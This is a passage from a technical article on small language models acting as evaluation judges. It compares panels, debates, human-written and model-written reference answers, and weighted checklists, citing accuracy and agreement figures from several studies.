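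The cheap-tier Claude Haiku 4.5 with both aids reached the highest accuracy in the study, 85.8%. Lail and Markham describe this as a gain of 13.5 points over the baseline, but the baseline is a single score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the gain includes the difference between the two models.

### Panels and debates

Different judges have different biases, so a panel could in principle cancel errors that repeated scores from one judge can't. How much it helps depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If $K$ judges each err with probability $\epsilon$ and their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the share of wrong votes on an item has a variance of

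$$\frac{\epsilon(1-\epsilon)}{K}\left[1 + (K-1)\bar\rho\right]$$

The variance of the judges' average error falls as $1/K$ when their errors are independent, but stays at the single-judge value of $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$ when the errors have a correlation of 1.

Laddha and colleagues formed all ten possible three-judge panels from the five best judges in *SLMJury*. The best panel's accuracy was 89.61%, just 0.06 points above Phi-4's alone, and the worst panel's was 88.82%. If three judges with an error rate of 10.5% erred independently, a majority vote would be wrong only 3% of the time, rather than the best panel's 10.4%, so the members evidently failed on mostly the same items. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, which a program produced.

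SAGE, the test suite from *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measures whether judges contradict themselves when the two answers swap places. A panel of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 contradicted itself on 11.6% of pairs whose answers differed clearly in quality, compared with 13.3% for its best member. On pairs of similar quality, the panel's rate was only slightly lower than its best member's, at 40.0% compared with 41.5%. These rates don't measure how accurate the judgements were.

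In a debate, the judges also read and criticise one another's verdicts before the final vote. Laddha and colleagues let three judges revise their verdicts for up to five rounds, and accuracy fell in every set-up. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. The best debate between different models reached 84.52%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. They suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that is confidently wrong can persuade one that was right.

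Debate reduced consistency even more. With ChatEval, a method in which copies of one model argue in different roles, Qwen3-4B contradicted itself on 33% of the easier pairs, up from 13%, and on 65% of the harder ones, up from 39%. Fewer rounds, another role and simultaneous arguments didn't fix this.

The larger Qwen3-30B seemed to benefit from debate on the harder pairs, where its rate fell from 65% to 52%. However, the study's main results put its rate without debate at only 41%, so the improvement may reflect an unusually poor baseline. A team with computing power to spare is better off averaging one judge's scores than having small judges debate.

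### Reference answers

A reference answer can supply a fact that every judge on a panel lacks. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 160 business and finance questions and 40 MT-Bench questions on mathematics and reasoning. Six models answered every question, and three annotators marked each answer as right or wrong. For the finance questions, the annotators were the professionals who wrote them.

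Five of the six models then acted as judges. These models had also answered the questions, so Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives the agreement between judge and annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, on which answer in a pair was right. The judge saw no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one written by a person.

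| Judge | Its own answer was | No reference | Own reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | right | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | wrong | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | right | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | wrong | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Without a human reference, all three judges did far worse on questions they had answered wrongly themselves, and Phi-4 did no better than chance on them. Random variation probably doesn't explain this, because each verdict was a majority vote over five runs. Judges that first wrote their own reference did no better on these questions, since that reference was usually wrong too.

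A human reference answer recovered most of the agreement that each judge lost on questions it couldn't answer itself. With the reference, Qwen2.5-7B reached a kappa of 0.63 on those questions, about the same as it had reached without a reference on questions it could answer. GPT-4o still did better than Qwen when it also had the reference. As in the solar-cell study by Han and colleagues, a small judge can still make mistakes when comparing a response with the correct answer.

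The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' average kappa was 0.46 without a reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked, and 0.69 with one written by a person. When the reference was deliberately wrong, kappa fell to 0.21, mainly because the judges rejected correct answers that didn't match it.

### References written by a large model

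Open-ended tasks often have no single right answer, but a judge can still compare responses with a good example. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had GPT-4o write a reference for each of 1,385 comparisons from five human-labelled datasets, mostly on following instructions. The judges were 11 open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

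Their prompt, RefEval, tells the judge how to use the reference: to check facts against it, to see how closely each output matches it and to mark down content that goes beyond it. The table compares this with other prompts, in per cent accuracy averaged over both orders of the outputs:

| Prompt | Judges up to 9B | Two judges of 70B and 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 67.9 | 81.3 |
| Judge writes its own reference | 68.5 | 82.9 |
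| GPT-4o's reference, little guidance | 69.4 | 82.6 |
| RefEval's instructions, no reference | 70.5 | 82.3 |
| RefEval | 77.1 | 84.0 |

The small judges gained 1.5 points from simply adding a reference, 2.6 from better instructions alone, and 9.2 from both together. A prompt optimiser could therefore be useful for tuning the instructions on how to use a reference, as well as inserting one. RefEval gives the small judges a $G_1$ of 69% and a $G_2$ of 49% against the two large ones.

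The averages hide large differences between models. Gemma-2-9B rose from 80.8% to 85.7%, level with Llama-3.1-70B. Llama-3-8B rose from 60.1% to 77.5%, but the new instructions alone, without a reference answer, produced 12 of those 17 points. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 did slightly better without the reference answer.

References from weaker models helped too. On four of the datasets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.0% without a reference, 73.1% with one from the older 7B model Tulu 2 and 73.5% with one from GPT-4o. This seems to conflict with the finance results, where references written by the judges themselves often failed. The results probably differ because it is easier for a small model to show what following an instruction looks like than to answer a hard accounting question.

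RefEval's rule against extra content may also lower the scores of good answers that take a different approach from the reference, so the method suits tasks where good answers look alike.

### Who supplies the reference

Krumdick and colleagues report that writing, cleaning and checking one question with its answer took a professional about an hour. At that rate, references for 40 questions take a working week. Having a large model write the references and a person check them should be quicker, but the check matters because 15 of the 40 GPT-4 references that came with their MT-Bench questions had a wrong answer or faulty reasoning.

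Reference answers are easiest to justify for a fixed set of test questions, because one reference serves for every answer to the same question. A judge that monitors live conversations constantly receives new questions, so a model has to write a reference for each one. A team could instead use that model as the judge. In the study by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o reached 86.9% as a judge with the plain prompt, almost 10 points more than the small judges reached with references from GPT-4o.

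The small judge is attractive when there are many answers to compare. To produce training data, Shi and colleagues compared five outputs for each of 60,000 instructions, making 600,000 comparisons in total. The large model DeepSeek-V3 wrote one reference answer per instruction, for about $40 in all, and a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters made the comparisons.

### Checklists

A small judge may know everything it needs and still fail to weigh several requirements at once. A checklist asks about them one by one. For the shop's refund questions, it might read:

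```
1. Does the answer give the refund amount?
2. Does it give the deadline?
3. Does it answer without sending the customer elsewhere?
```

The judge replies yes or no to each question, and a program combines the replies:

$$s = \frac{\sum_j w_j a_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and $w_j$ is the weight of question $j$. An answer that lacks only the deadline gets 0.67 if all weights are equal. If the annotators care more about the deadline, doubling its weight lowers the score to 0.5. A team can fit these weights to labelled examples, which is another way to teach a judge the local scoring policy. With 40 labels, though, it can fit only a few weights reliably, so equal weights are a sensible starting point.

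Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) use a checklist in this way in *RocketEval*. A strong model writes the questions, a small model answers them, and human annotations set the weights. With Gemma-2-2B as the judge, Wei and colleagues report a correlation of 0.965 with human preferences on MT-Bench and WildBench, comparable to GPT-4o's, at less than a fiftieth of the cost in large evaluations.

That is remarkable for a model with 2 billion parameters, but a correlation this high probably describes how well the judge ranks whole models. In the study by Thakur and colleagues, even Mistral 7B reached 0.98 on such a ranking, despite many wrong verdicts. The result is therefore weak evidence that such a judge can filter individual answers.

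Yes-or-no questions also leave less room for interpretation than a scale. *CheckEval* (2025) breaks general criteria into such questions, which raised the average agreement among 12 judge models by 0.45. More importantly, it also reports a strong correlation with human judgements.

Keeping the criteria fixed may matter as much as the yes-or-no format. In the *SAGE* tests, judges wrote a rubric once per question and used it for every pair of answers. This cut the rate of contradictory verdicts by 16%, though a judge can also apply poor criteria consistently.

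Checklists don't always help. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that the best way to write them depends on the judge and the task. It also found that using a checklist only for items on which repeated verdicts disagreed sometimes improved the results. A team that already averages several scores can identify these items without running the judge again.

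The wording of a checklist question determines what a small judge needs to know. The judge can answer "Does it give the deadline?" just by reading the response, but it needs the shop's policy to answer "Is the deadline correct?" Writing the right deadline into the question, as in "Does it say 30 days?", turns the checklist into a short reference answer.
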